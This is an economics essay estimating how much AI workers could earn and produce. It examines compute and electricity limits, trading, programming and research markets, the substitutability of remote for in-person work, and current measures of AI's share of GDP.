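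Electricity is a tighter limit. According to Epoch AI, a megawatt can power roughly 750 to 1,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the type of chip. At 1,000 per megawatt, 250 million H100-equivalents would need 250 gigawatts, not counting cooling, or about 2,200 terawatt-hours if they ran all year.

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that the world's data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, up from about 485 in 2025. AI accounts for around three-quarters of the increase, or about 390 terawatt-hours. That could run about 44 million more H100-equivalents, enough for 640 million AI workers at GPT-5's efficiency.

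More efficient chips would let the same electricity support more workers. Dean expected the power needed for each H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment, to fall to 550 watts by 2027, at which point 390 terawatt-hours could support about 1.2 billion workers. He also expected AI data centers to add 47 gigawatts between 2025 and 2027. At full power, that added capacity would use slightly more electricity than the agency expects AI to add by 2030. The agency expects slower growth partly because new data centers have to wait for grid connections, and because chip packaging, memory and power equipment are scarce. It doesn't expect developers to build every project they have planned.

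By these figures, electricity would support only about a third of the 3.6 billion workers in 2030. But a threefold gain in software efficiency would be enough to support them all, and efficiency has recently risen nearly ninefold a year. Electricity would hold the number of AI workers below the number of human workers in 2030 only if efficiency gains slowed sharply, or if companies used most of those gains to give each AI worker harder tasks.

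## What AI scientists, programmers and traders could earn

Even if there were enough chips and electricity for billions of AI workers, their owners would still need customers. Karnofsky had in mind jobs in science, software engineering and quantitative trading, which pay people well today. But the world spends only about $6 trillion a year on all three combined, or 5 percent of its GDP.

| Occupation | World spending per year, roughly | Per AI worker, if 300 million took all of it |
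|---|---|---|
| Trading | $0.4 trillion | $1,250 |
| Software and programmers | $3.2 trillion | $10,700 |
| Scientific and industrial research | $2.4 trillion | $8,000 |
| All three | $6 trillion | $20,000 |

To match world GDP, each of the 300 million AI workers would need to earn $394,000 a year. The $20,000 figure is itself too high, because the table counts programmers at software companies twice and includes the cost of laboratories and equipment. AI workers could match the human economy through these occupations only if people spent about 20 times as much on this work as they do now.

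### Trading

Jane Street, a New York firm that trades with its own money, took in $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, more than any bank. Anirban Sen of Reuters reported about $12.3 billion for Hudson River Trading and $12.2 billion for Citadel Securities. According to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026), all such firms made $114 billion and banks made another $260.7 billion from trading, for a total of about $375 billion. That total excludes hedge funds, which invest their clients' money. They manage roughly $5 trillion, so even a 10 percent return would add only $500 billion.

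These results were unusually good, with revenue at the non-bank firms rising 45 percent in 2025, partly because their investments in other companies gained value. Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026), the research firm that compiled the totals, doesn't know whether the increase will last. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) report in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* that the firm's July losses came partly from its stake in a hedge fund that had bet on AI. Jane Street had still made more than $40 billion for the year by mid-August.

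Jane Street, with only 3,500 employees, took in about $11.3 million per person in 2025. Quartz (2026) puts average pay there at $2.68 million. If workers each brought in as much as a Jane Street employee, 33,000 of them would take all $375 billion, so a million copies of such a trader could not each bring in that much.

Most trading profit also comes from other traders. If you buy a share from me for $50 and it is worth $52 the next day, you gain the $2 that I would have had, and the company produces no more than before. Investors as a group earn the market's return, so one can beat it only if others fall short of it. Market makers are a partial exception because they provide a service, charging a small margin to stand ready to buy or sell at any moment. This brought the non-bank firms among them $30.2 billion in 2025.

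In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why traders can make money from research. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, research would earn nothing and people would stop doing it, so prices have to stay wrong by enough to pay for the research. If AI made research much cheaper, traders would find smaller pricing mistakes worth correcting, and less profit would be left in the market.

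Jonathan Berk and Richard Green added in 2004 that investors pour money into a fund that beats the market until they do no better than they would in an index fund. Returns fall because the fund's larger orders push prices against it. The manager may be just as skilled as before but can't apply that skill profitably to unlimited amounts of money.

Suppose a strategy returns 20 percent on the first dollar, and the return falls by 1 percentage point for every $100 million that anyone invests in it. The only trader who knows the strategy would invest $1 billion, earn 10 percent and make $100 million a year. Now suppose equally skilled traders discover it too, and each invests whatever is most profitable given what the others invest.

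| Traders using the strategy | Return | Total profit | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $100 million | $100 million |
| 10 | 1.8% | $33 million | $3.3 million |
| 100 | 0.2% | $3.9 million | $39,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | $400,000 | $400 |

Adding traders reduces the total profit as well as each trader's share of it. The coordinating AIs that Karnofsky was worried about could avoid reducing the total profit by investing only $1 billion between them, but they would still make no more than $100 million from the strategy.

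Trading could matter more for control of resources than for GDP, since it moves wealth from one owner to another. But at today's scale, AIs would gain control slowly. If they collected the whole $375 billion every year for ten years and spent nothing, they would have $3.75 trillion, which is less than 1 percent of the world's wealth if that wealth is about four times world GDP.

### How AI models have traded so far

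Most AI models that have traded by themselves in public have lost money. In October 2025, the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency for 17 days in a contest called Alpha Arena. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances of $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek. The other four lost between 42 and 59 percent, and the six together lost about 30 percent. GPT-5 came last, and Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts its loss higher, at more than 62 percent.

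Nof1 then ran four two-week contests in which eight models traded American technology stocks. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of their money overall, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Given the same instructions, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. The report also cites a blogger who tracked 11 trading contests. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. In a short contest with several models, one will often win by luck.

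*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger group of agents. For three weeks in February and March 2026, 3,505 agents traded their users' real cryptocurrency in a market of 12 joke tokens. The median agent lost about half its money, and only 16 percent made a profit. All of them ran on the same model, and they often made the same trades at the same time. On March 1, 1,544 of them bought one token within an hour, at up to 441 purchases a minute.

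Agents in that contest paid a 2.3 percent fee on every trade, which made it hard to profit. An agent that bought and sold with all its money 15 times would lose half of it to fees. The agents made about 300,000 transactions, or 86 each, so fees may explain much of the loss. But users withdrew 92 percent of the money they had put in, so either the larger accounts did better than the typical one or users took out money that their agents hadn't traded.

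Barton and colleagues also studied a second group of agents, which traded mostly with simulated money, from June to August 2026. In one week, 15 percent of these agents were ahead, compared with 53 percent of human amateurs on the same exchange. The researchers then gave several leading models 416 of the situations these agents had faced and found no measurable difference in how well the models decided.

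Some AI models make money trading, but that may not reflect skill. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, ten models traded at live market prices for six weeks from April 2026, with returns ranging from a 15.1 percent loss to a 9.9 percent gain. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tried to separate skill from luck by running six models through past markets 91 times. No run showed a statistically significant return from picking stocks well. In the median run, 78 percent of the return came from simply holding stocks or from favoring types of stock that happened to do well. The models earned just as much when Wang stopped giving them news.

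Backtests like Wang's can easily make a strategy look better than it is. A simple rule for trading on earnings news appeared to make 0.32 percent per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date. Many of those headlines had come out after the market closed, so nobody could have traded on them at that day's price. When Wang used exact publication times, the rule lost money.

The public record may still understate what AI can earn. Wang tested small and mid-size models, and a hedge fund could give a model better data and faster trading than these contests did. Mannix (2026), in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, thinks models are now good enough at mathematics to help with research. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk, quoted by ThinkAdvisor, points out that anyone with a working AI strategy would keep it secret.

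Bridgewater, one of the largest hedge funds, says in *AIA Labs* that its AI systems manage billions of dollars and earn more than market exposure alone would explain, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Institutional Investor reports that Bridgewater's fund for these systems gained 11 percent in 2025, while its flagship fund gained 34 percent. The first company with a much better AI trader could make a fortune, but competition would eliminate most of that profit once rivals had equally good ones.

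### Programming

Programming is a much larger market than trading, and a new program is useful to people besides its owner. Gartner, a research firm, forecast in October 2025 that the world would spend about $1.4 trillion on software in 2026. Many programmers work for banks, carmakers and other companies that don't sell software. SlashData, which surveys developers, estimated in early 2025 that there were about 36 million professional programmers. At an average of $50,000 each a year, they would cost another $1.8 trillion.

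How much AI programmers could earn depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which customers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1 percent. As the price falls, customers spend more in total if the elasticity is above one and less if it is below one.

Suppose 100 million AI programmers join the 36 million people, each doing as much work in a year as a person. Customers now have to buy 3.8 times as much programming, and the price falls until they do:

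new pay = $50,000 × (36 ÷ 136)^(1 ÷ elasticity).

| | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay for each programmer, human or AI | $3,500 | $25,700 |
| Earnings of the 100 million AI programmers | $350 billion | $2.6 trillion |
| Earnings of all programmers | $480 billion | $3.5 trillion |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the 136 million together would earn about a quarter of what the 36 million people earn now. The yearly wage of $3,500 is $1.75 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. Some AI programmers would not earn enough to pay for their chips, so their owners would shut them down or give them other work. With an elasticity of 2, total earnings would nearly double.

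Even then, programming alone would not easily produce an economy the size of ours. At the same elasticity, matching world GDP would take about 155 billion AI programmers, each earning $760 a year. That could happen only if the chips and electricity for an hour of a programmer's work cost less than 38 cents.

History gives some reason to expect a high elasticity. In the early 1950s, programmers wrote detailed instructions for one particular machine. Since then, programming languages and free libraries of code have made each programmer far more productive, and companies have hired many more of them. However, computers also got cheaper over the same period, which would have increased demand for programs anyway.

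The main reason to expect a lower elasticity is that customers don't buy programming by itself. A software company also has to find out what people want, sell the product and help customers use it. The economist John Hicks worked out how this affects demand for one part of a product. When the prices of the other parts stay the same,

elasticity for programming = s × η + (1 − s) × σ.

Here s is programming's share of the cost of software, η is the price elasticity of demand for software, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between programming and everything else. Suppose η is 2, so customers respond strongly to lower prices, and σ is 0.3. If programming is 70 percent of the cost, the elasticity of demand for programming is about 1.5. If it is 30 percent, the elasticity is 0.8, and cheaper programming reduces programmers' total earnings. Because σ is below one, s also shrinks as programming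 gets cheaper, which lowers the elasticity further.

This is the weak-link argument within one industry. Jones and Tonetti found that infinitely good software would raise total US output by only about 2 percent. AI workers could earn more if they also took over sales and customer support, because they would then be doing more of what the customer pays for.

### What an hour of coding costs

The example assumed that AI programmers earn the most customers are willing to pay. But when several companies sell equally good AI workers, the price is likely to fall toward the cost of running them.

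Epoch AI compared what a software engineer and GPT-5 would cost for a debugging task that takes the engineer an hour. The engineer might earn $50 to $100, while GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 at $10 per million tokens. The GPT-5 estimate leaves out the cost of the text the model has to read and of the time someone spends checking its work. If an engineer earning $75 an hour takes ten minutes to check it, that adds $12.50, which is more than the AI's work cost.

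A monopoly could still charge almost as much as the engineer, but if two companies had equally good AIs, each could win customers by slightly undercutting the other. Neither would want to charge less than the cost of chips and electricity. They would also have to recover the cost of training, so some companies might give up, letting the others charge more. Open models make it harder to keep prices high, because anyone with enough chips can run them.

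Customers would get most of the savings from this competition. If an AI does a $75 task for $5, the customer saves $70, and the AI company has to pay for its chips out of the $5. Customers that compete with each other would have to pass much of the $70 on to their own buyers through lower prices. If chips were scarce, AI companies would bid up chip prices, and more of the money would go to chipmakers and data-center owners.

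Karnofsky's claim holds only if each of his 300 million copies earns about $45 an hour. If they charged $10 for each hour of human work they replaced, they would bring in $26 trillion a year, a little over a fifth of world GDP. At $1, they would bring in about 2 percent.

Companies are already paying much less for some work. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used data from Ramp, an expense management company, to study firms that had hired freelancers online before ChatGPT came out. By the second quarter of 2025, more than half of these firms were spending nothing on such freelancers. Stevens estimates that for every dollar cut from freelance spending, the firms that had relied on freelancers most spent only 3 cents more on AI, while the next most reliant group spent 30 cents more.

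Both figures are rough. In the first group, freelancers' share of spending fell by 15 percentage points and AI's share rose by 0.8, which would suggest that firms added about 5 cents of AI spending for each dollar they cut from freelancers, instead of 3. Those firms' freelance spending also seems to have been falling before ChatGPT came out. The data leave out spending on AI from Google and Microsoft, as well as the pay of engineers who set up the AI systems, so the true savings were probably smaller.

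### Science

According to UNESCO's statistics, the world spends about 2 percent of its GDP on research and development, or around $2.4 trillion a year. Governments and companies set most of this money aside in budgets. If AI made research ten times cheaper and the budgets stayed the same, governments and companies would get ten times as much research, but scientists and their AI replacements together would earn no more than scientists do now.

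Budgets would probably grow if research became a better investment, and the owners of AI scientists could also sell inventions directly. But inventors usually receive only a small part of what their inventions are worth. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators between 1948 and 2001 had earned profits above the normal return on their investment equal to about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations. Customers got most of the rest, because competitors copied the inventions and prices fell.

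At that rate, an invention worth $1 billion to society earns its inventor $22 million in extra profit. AI scientists would have to produce inventions worth about $5,400 trillion a year, or 45 times world GDP, to make $118 trillion a year this way. That would make people so much richer that the AI scientists' income might still look small next to the economy of that time.

The 2.2 percent is an average over the whole economy, and some inventors do much better. Drug companies, for example, can charge high prices while they have a patent. A company with millions of AI scientists might keep its discoveries secret and use them in its own factories. But it would still need the factories, and competitors with equally good scientists might soon make the same discoveries.

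A patent goes to whoever is first, so the average reward shrinks when many equally good AIs work on the same invention. If 1,000 AI laboratories compete for a patent worth $1 billion and each has the same chance, each will make $1 million on average, and will lose money on average if it spends more than that on the project. Society gets one invention, and the other 999 laboratories may have little to sell.

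Discoveries also take time to earn money. A new drug often takes more than ten years to reach patients, and most candidates that enter human trials fail. To an investor who wants a return of 10 percent a year, a dollar received in 12 years is worth only 32 cents today. AI could shorten the laboratory work and choose better candidates, but the company would still have to wait for the trials. A program, by comparison, can start earning money the day someone finishes it. AI scientists could therefore be very valuable long before they had earned enough to buy many more chips.

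### New kinds of work

However, AI workers wouldn't have to stay in today's markets. If AI programmers were earning $3,500 a year, their owners would move them to accounting, design or other computer-based jobs. AI workers might also do work that nobody buys now because human labor is too expensive. A small shop could have its own software department, and a patient with a rare disease could have a team of researchers working on their case.

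People have often underestimated this kind of growth. David Autor and his colleagues found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs that weren't census categories in 1940. An economist in 1940 who added up spending on existing occupations would have missed much of the later economy. The $6 trillion estimate also adds up spending on existing occupations, so it can't be an upper limit on what AI workers will earn.

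Stevens's data show some signs of new demand. Freelancers received 0.66 percent of the firms' spending in late 2021, while OpenAI and Anthropic received 2.85 percent in the third quarter of 2025. So most of the AI spending can't have come from what the firms used to pay freelancers, though some of it may have replaced spending on employees or other software.

AI prices and revenue also suggest that demand is growing quickly. If the price of a unit of AI work fell 13-fold in a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, and customers spent 4.5 times as much, in line with the revenue growth that 80,000 Hours reports, they would be buying about 58 times as much AI work. That implies an elasticity of demand of about 1.6.

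The true elasticity is probably lower. Customers would have bought more even if prices had stayed the same, because AI became able to do new tasks and many customers were trying it for the first time. The elasticity could also fall as AI spreads, if customers buy the most valuable work first.

A better test would follow the same customers and the same tasks for several years. If the price of AI bookkeeping fell tenfold and firms that already used it spent more on bookkeeping, demand would be elastic even without new customers or new abilities. It would also help to know how much AI companies earn from work that customers had never paid people to do, and whether they can still charge well above the cost of compute once rivals offer equally good models.

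## How well remote work can replace work done in person

AI scientists, programmers and traders would work remotely, so their earnings would depend on how far customers can replace in-person work with remote work. For the AI economy to rival the human one without robots, the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work, σ, would probably have to be above one. Published estimates range from 0.3 to almost 13, partly because economists have measured different things.

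### How much work people can do remotely

In 2025, Matthew Barnett estimated for Epoch AI how much the US economy would grow if AI took over all remote work and nothing else. To measure how much work is remote, he had OpenAI's GPT-4o go through the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and label those that a person could do from home with a computer and an internet connection. It labeled 34 percent of the tasks as remote, and Barnett checked a small random sample by hand.

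The economists Dingel and Neiman had earlier estimated that Americans could do 37 percent of jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. They used surveys of working conditions to rule out jobs, such as those in which most people worked outdoors every day. Barnett found that the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13 percent of occupations. He thinks the gap may exist because Dingel and Neiman wanted to know what people could manage during a pandemic, when a video call with a doctor was good enough.

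Every task counts equally toward the 34 percent, regardless of its value. Jobs that people can do from home pay more than average, so remote tasks probably account for more than 34 percent of wages. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a model published by the Anthropic Institute, counts 62.4 percent of American workers as having cognitive jobs, but this broader category includes nurses and teachers, who do much of their work in person.

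### From a doubling to a 300-fold increase

Barnett combined the two kinds of work in one production function:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Y is total output, R is the number of remote workers (human or AI), N is the number of in-person workers, α is the weight on remote work and A is the level of technology. The function has the same form as Jones and Tonetti's, but it combines two kinds of work instead of a long list of tasks.

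Barnett set α at 0.34 and supposed that companies ran enough AI workers to multiply remote work by 100 to 1,000. He also supposed that half of the displaced office workers moved into in-person jobs. If 34 of every 100 workers are remote, then 17 of them move, and the in-person workforce grows from 66 to 83, or 1.26-fold. Counting today's output and today's amount of each kind of work as 1, a thousandfold increase in remote work gives

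σ = 0.5: Y = 1 ÷ (0.34 ÷ 1,000 + 0.66 ÷ 1.26) = about 1.9

σ = 10: Y = (0.34 × 1,000^0.9 + 0.66 × 1.26^0.9)^(1/0.9) = about 300.

The first is Barnett's conservative case, in which the economy roughly doubles. He thinks the second is more likely and says the economy would grow more than tenfold in it. This understates the growth, since his function gives a 31-fold increase even if remote work increases only 100-fold. The table also includes some values of σ from other studies.

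| σ | Output if remote work grows 100-fold | Output if it grows 1,000-fold | Remote work's share of income after 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times today's | 1.5 times | Almost zero |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 0.1% |
| 1.8 | 15 times | 110 times | 91% |
| 4 | 26 times | 240 times | 99% |
| 10 | 31 times | 300 times | Over 99% |

In the conservative case, the economy doubles and people are better off, but the AI workers earn almost nothing for their owners.

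If σ is well above one, AI workers wouldn't need a thousandfold increase to earn more than today's total output. Suppose each kind of work is paid what an extra unit of it adds to output, and half the office workers move as before. With σ between 1.8 and 10, AI workers' income would match today's output once they did three to five times as much remote work as people do now. The world has about a billion knowledge workers, so that would be the work of three to five billion people. With σ at 0.5, AI workers' income would peak at about 27 percent of today's output, when they did slightly more remote work than people do now. Adding more AI workers after that would reduce their total pay.

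Barnett based his high estimate of σ mainly on evidence from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home, yet GDP fell only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and millions of people had stopped working altogether. He argues that output would have fallen much further if remote and in-person work were strong complements. When he fitted his function to US data since 2008, he got 12.9, though he warns against trusting the exact figure.

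He based the low value on food, the most pessimistic comparison he could think of. A starving person has little use for a refrigerator, yet economists often set σ between food and everything else at around 0.5.

### Why a high elasticity might not last

A constant σ above one oddly implies that output stays above zero even when nobody does any in-person work. With σ at 10, Americans could stop all farming, building and nursing and still produce 30 percent of what they produce now. So σ can't be 10 for every change, even if it is for small ones.

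*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related criticism. It argues that a high σ today can't rule out a bottleneck once one kind of work has grown enormously, because σ can fall as that work grows.

Suppose a town has two clinics that patients like equally well. The video clinic needs three hours of remote work and one hour of in-person work for each patient, while the ordinary clinic needs one hour of remote work and three in person. With 35 remote hours and 65 in-person hours a day, the staff can treat 5 patients at the video clinic and 20 at the ordinary one.

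Now AI workers add remote hours. Each patient who switches to the video clinic uses two more remote hours and frees two in-person hours. Remote work is replacing in-person work one for one, so an economist who measured σ at this stage would find it extremely high. Once there are 195 remote hours, everyone uses the video clinic and the town can treat 65 patients a day. Adding more remote hours doesn't increase that number, because each patient still needs an hour in person. With 35,000 remote hours, a thousand times the original number, the town still treats 65 patients a day, only 2.6 times as many as at first.

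The forum author models accounting and bricklaying firms instead of clinics. Both kinds of firm combine remote and in-person work in nearly fixed proportions, but customers readily switch between their products. In one version, σ for the whole economy starts just above 10, yet output stops growing at about 2.3 times its original level. In another, accounting needs almost no in-person work, and output grows about 50-fold.

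The limit therefore depends on how far products that need hardly any in-person work can satisfy people's wants. Films, software and legal advice might qualify, but meals, houses and surgery don't.

*Comment on Barnett (2025)* also gives evidence that real firms are inflexible. It cites a widely used model by Baqaee and Farhi, which sets σ at 0.9 between the industries that consumers buy from and at only 0.001 between the materials and services that firms buy from each other. By that standard, 0.5 is not a pessimistic lower bound. The paper acknowledges that such numbers are notoriously hard to estimate.

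Barnett corrected an error the critic found in his graphs and allowed for displaced workers finding in-person jobs. Neither change addresses the argument that σ could fall. But his conservative case gives a result similar to that of a fall in σ, because he assumes a low σ from the start.

### What working from home can show

Before the pandemic, Americans worked remotely on about 5 percent of their paid workdays. That share rose to over 60 percent at the peak and was still about 30 percent in December 2023, according to a San Francisco Fed letter quoted in beSpacific's *Does Working from Home Boost Productivity Growth?* (2024). The Hoover Institution gives 28 percent for 2024. People could clearly do much more of their work from home than they did before the pandemic.

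But most people who worked remotely in 2020 were doing their usual jobs from home. Farmers, builders and nurses kept going to work, so 2020 did not show how well remote work could make up for their absence. It is therefore better evidence about α, the share of work that people can do remotely, than about σ.

Barnett says this explanation wouldn't change his conclusion, because AI could then take over a larger share of the work. He is right that the effect on GDP would still be large. If 60 percent of work were remote, σ were 0.5 and half the displaced workers moved, a thousandfold increase in remote work would make the economy more than four times as large. But AI workers would receive less than 1 percent of the income, so the two explanations imply very different sizes for a virtual economy.

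The pandemic data have other problems. The forum critic points out that the tasks people moved online were probably the easiest to move. The US government also spent heavily to support the economy. Official statistics may also have missed a fall in quality when, for example, doctors saw patients by video.

Social distancing also made office work so much less productive in 2020 that working from home looked better by comparison, according to Davis, Ghent and Gregory in *The work-from-home technology boon* (2021).

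The same economists have made a more careful estimate of how well days at home replace days at the office. A 2023 revision of *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences* (Davis, Ghent and Gregory, 2020) puts σ at 3.6, with a 95 percent interval from 1.002 to 6.105, whereas Davis and colleagues had put it at about 5 in 2021. The economists rely partly on habits from before the pandemic, when only about 12 percent of those who ever worked from home usually did so. If home and office were perfect substitutes, more people would presumably have chosen one and stayed there.

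The estimate covers only jobs that people can do from home, so it helps predict how often a lawyer will go to the office. It doesn't measure how well remote work can replace physical work such as roof repair, which an AI lawyer couldn't do.

### Estimates from other kinds of work

Korinek and colleagues assume a σ of 0.5 between tasks. They took the number from a 2022 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, but it originally comes from Humlum's *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019). Humlum studied Danish manufacturers between 1995 and 2015 and divided their employees into production workers, technical workers and everyone else. He estimated how firms changed this mix when relative wages changed. Because wages and hiring affect each other, he used firms' past wages and decisions to isolate the effect of wages on hiring.

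Humlum's estimate is 0.49, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, which means that if technical workers' pay rose by 10 percent relative to production workers' pay, firms would employ about 5 percent fewer technical workers relative to production workers. This is direct evidence about different kinds of workers, but the split between production and technical workers is not the same as the split between in-person and remote workers, because a technical worker may spend all day next to a machine.

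Humlum's estimate also covers only substitution within a firm. Customers can switch between firms too, as patients did between the two clinics, and Humlum assumes they do so readily, with a price elasticity of demand of 4 for each firm's products. σ between the same groups of workers could therefore be well above 0.49 across the whole economy.

Burstein, Morales and Vogel (2019), in *Changes in Between-Group Inequality*, found a higher number for the American labor market as a whole from 1984 to 2003. Using data on how much different groups of workers used computers in each occupation, they estimate σ between 30 occupations at 1.81, with a 95 percent interval from 1.10 to 2.52, or at 2.10 if they allow for separate trends over time. But this average includes many pairs of similar jobs. A company might easily replace some of its clerks with salespeople without being able to replace a carpenter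 with either.

The studies behind Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 may be a poor guide to newer machines. *Robots and Wage Polarization* (Adachi, 2024) found that robots replace production workers more readily than ordinary equipment does, so past estimates may understate how easily AI will replace people at particular tasks. That doesn't mean one finished task will substitute more easily for another.

Barnett preferred to compare skilled and unskilled workers, since remote work often requires a degree. He cited a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. Most of the estimates were between 1 and 3, but the reviewers concluded that published studies were biased toward lower numbers and that the true value was closer to 4. The published version of the review, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*, gives a mean of 4 and a lower bound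 of 2.

An earlier version by Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, came to the opposite conclusion. It corrected 729 estimates from 76 studies for the same two kinds of bias and got a σ of 0.6 to 0.9 for the United States. It is hard to have much confidence in a σ of 4 when much the same evidence can put σ on either side of one. Skill is also a poor guide to whether work can be done remotely, because surgeons have to be in the room and many call center workers don't.

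| Source | What replaces what | Evidence | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks | Assumed, based on studies of capital and labor | 0.3 |
| Humlum | Three groups of workers within a firm | Danish manufacturers, 1995–2015 | 0.49 |
| Korinek and colleagues | Tasks | Assumed, based on Humlum | 0.5 |
| Havranek and colleagues | Skilled and unskilled workers | 76 studies, corrected for bias | 0.6–0.9 |
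| Burstein and colleagues | 30 occupations | US workers, 1984–2003 | 1.8 |
| Davis and colleagues | Days at home and at the office | US jobs that people can do from home | 3.6 |
| *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* | Skilled and unskilled workers | Later version of the review by Havranek and colleagues | 4 |
| Barnett | Remote and in-person workers | US economy since 2008 | 12.9 |

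Only the last row measures what Karnofsky's claim depends on, and it is the least reliable. The other numbers are consistent with both sides' positions. σ may be above one while customers can still shift their spending toward mostly remote products, and then fall below one when few such opportunities remain. AI workers could match today's economy only if they could do several times as much remote work as people do now before σ fell below one, and nobody has measured at what point that would happen.

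### Office workers in physical jobs

If a shortage of in-person work limits output, displaced office workers can ease it by becoming electricians or carers. In Barnett's function with σ at 0.5, unlimited remote work raises output to 1.5 times today's level if none of them move to in-person work, 1.9 times if half do and 2.3 times if all do. In the clinic example, if the remote staff retrained and worked all their 35 hours in person, the town could treat 100 patients a day instead of 65.

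These moves would also help the owners of AI workers, because remote work is worth more when there are more people to use it. With σ at 0.5, AI workers could earn at most about 13 percent of today's output if nobody moves, or 27 percent if half the office workers do.

Half is a lot of people, though, and they may be slow to change occupations. Korinek and colleagues report that in normal times only one in seven unemployed Americans who find a job switches between cognitive work and other work. In their model, an unemployed worker's search for a job in the other group is only 17 percent as effective as a search in their own. In their most extreme scenario, where many more office workers have to switch, they lower this to 4 percent. They also assume, optimistically, that workers who switch immediately earn as much as everyone else in the new occupation.

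The jobs that office workers could switch to most easily may be disappearing too. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) finds that automation and AI affect clusters of occupations with similar skills. An accountant could retrain as a financial analyst more easily than as a plumber, but AI may be doing the analyst's job as well. As a result, few people change jobs, and the wage gap between affected and unaffected occupations grows.

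Over longer periods, workers lose much less if they can change occupations. Humlum estimates that industrial robots reduced the real wages of Danish production workers in manufacturing by 6 percent, and that the loss would have been five times as large if workers couldn't change occupations. Younger workers benefited most from being able to switch, while the losses fell mainly on older ones. AI would require moves in roughly the opposite direction, from desks to building sites and hospitals. Those moves might be easier for a 25-year-old than for someone who has spent 30 years in an office.

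### Watching what people spend

The best way to settle the disagreement would be to track spending on remote and in-person work as AI gets cheaper. If the price of remote work fell tenfold relative to in-person work, its share of total spending would fall from 34 percent to about 14 percent with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, but rise to about 77 percent with a σ of 1.8.

Researchers would again have to follow the same tasks over time. They could start with building firms, which buy both design work and manual labor. If AI made designs ten times cheaper and the firms then spent a larger share of their budgets on design, σ would be above one for building. It would be below one if they spent the savings on more bricklayers. Researchers would also have to count all the design work, including any that people still did, because otherwise AI's share could rise just from replacing human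 designers.

σ may change as remote work becomes more plentiful, so one measurement wouldn't be enough. If Jones and Tonetti are right, remote work's share of spending should fall from the start, whereas Barnett's optimistic case implies it will keep rising. If the forum critic is right, the share could rise for years before falling.

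## How large the AI economy is now

Nobody has measured σ for remote and in-person work, but economists and companies have figures for current AI sales. The AI economy is still less than 1 percent of the size of the human economy at current prices, though the same output would be worth as much as the whole American economy at 2023 prices.

### An island of data centers

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) imagine that all the data centers and AI laboratories in the United States are on an island with its own national accounts. People and power stations are off the island, so it imports labor and electricity. Its GDP, which they call AI GDP, is the value of everything it produces minus the value of its imports.

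The island exports the answers, code and other work that AI models produce for people and companies. It invests by training new models. Korinek and McKelvey treat a trained model as capital because it improves the island's output in later years, much as statisticians already treat research and development. New chips and data centers are also investment, but the island has to import them, so they add nothing to its GDP in the year it buys them.

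| Item | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI services sold to people and companies (exports) | $164.4 billion |
| Training new models (investment) | $109.6 billion |
| Electricity (import) | −$11.9 billion |
| Labor to build and run AI services (import) | −$11.0 billion |
| Data center labor (import) | −$0.4 billion |
| AI GDP | $250.7 billion |

The total is about 0.8 percent of US GDP, similar to the revenue of American airlines. It was $41.9 billion in 2023 and has grown by about 145 percent a year since.

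These figures come mostly from electricity use, because AI companies publish little about their costs. Korinek and McKelvey estimated how much power AI data centers used, converted it into hours of chip time and multiplied by the chips' rental price. This gave $219 billion for 2025. They then assumed that companies used half of this computing for training and half for serving customers, and that AI services sold for 1.5 times the cost of the computing needed to run them.

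The split between training and serving customers has little effect on the estimate of AI GDP. If 60 percent of the computing had served customers, AI GDP would have been about $260 billion. The markup has a larger effect, since removing it would lower AI GDP to $196 billion.

The most doubtful part of the total is the $110 billion for training. Nobody outside the AI economy bought that output, so Korinek and McKelvey value it at what the computing cost. A company that spends $1 billion training a model therefore adds $1 billion to AI GDP, even if a rival releases a better model the next month.

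### From $250 billion to $31 trillion

Real GDP measures growth in the quantity of output by valuing each year's output at constant prices. When Korinek and McKelvey applied this method to AI, they had to account for a very large fall in prices.

They sorted models into bands by test score and tracked the lowest token price in each band. That price fell by about 97 percent a year, so each year a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens of the same quality. But answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as many answers. For training, they used an estimate that reaching a given level of performance takes about two-thirds less computing each year.

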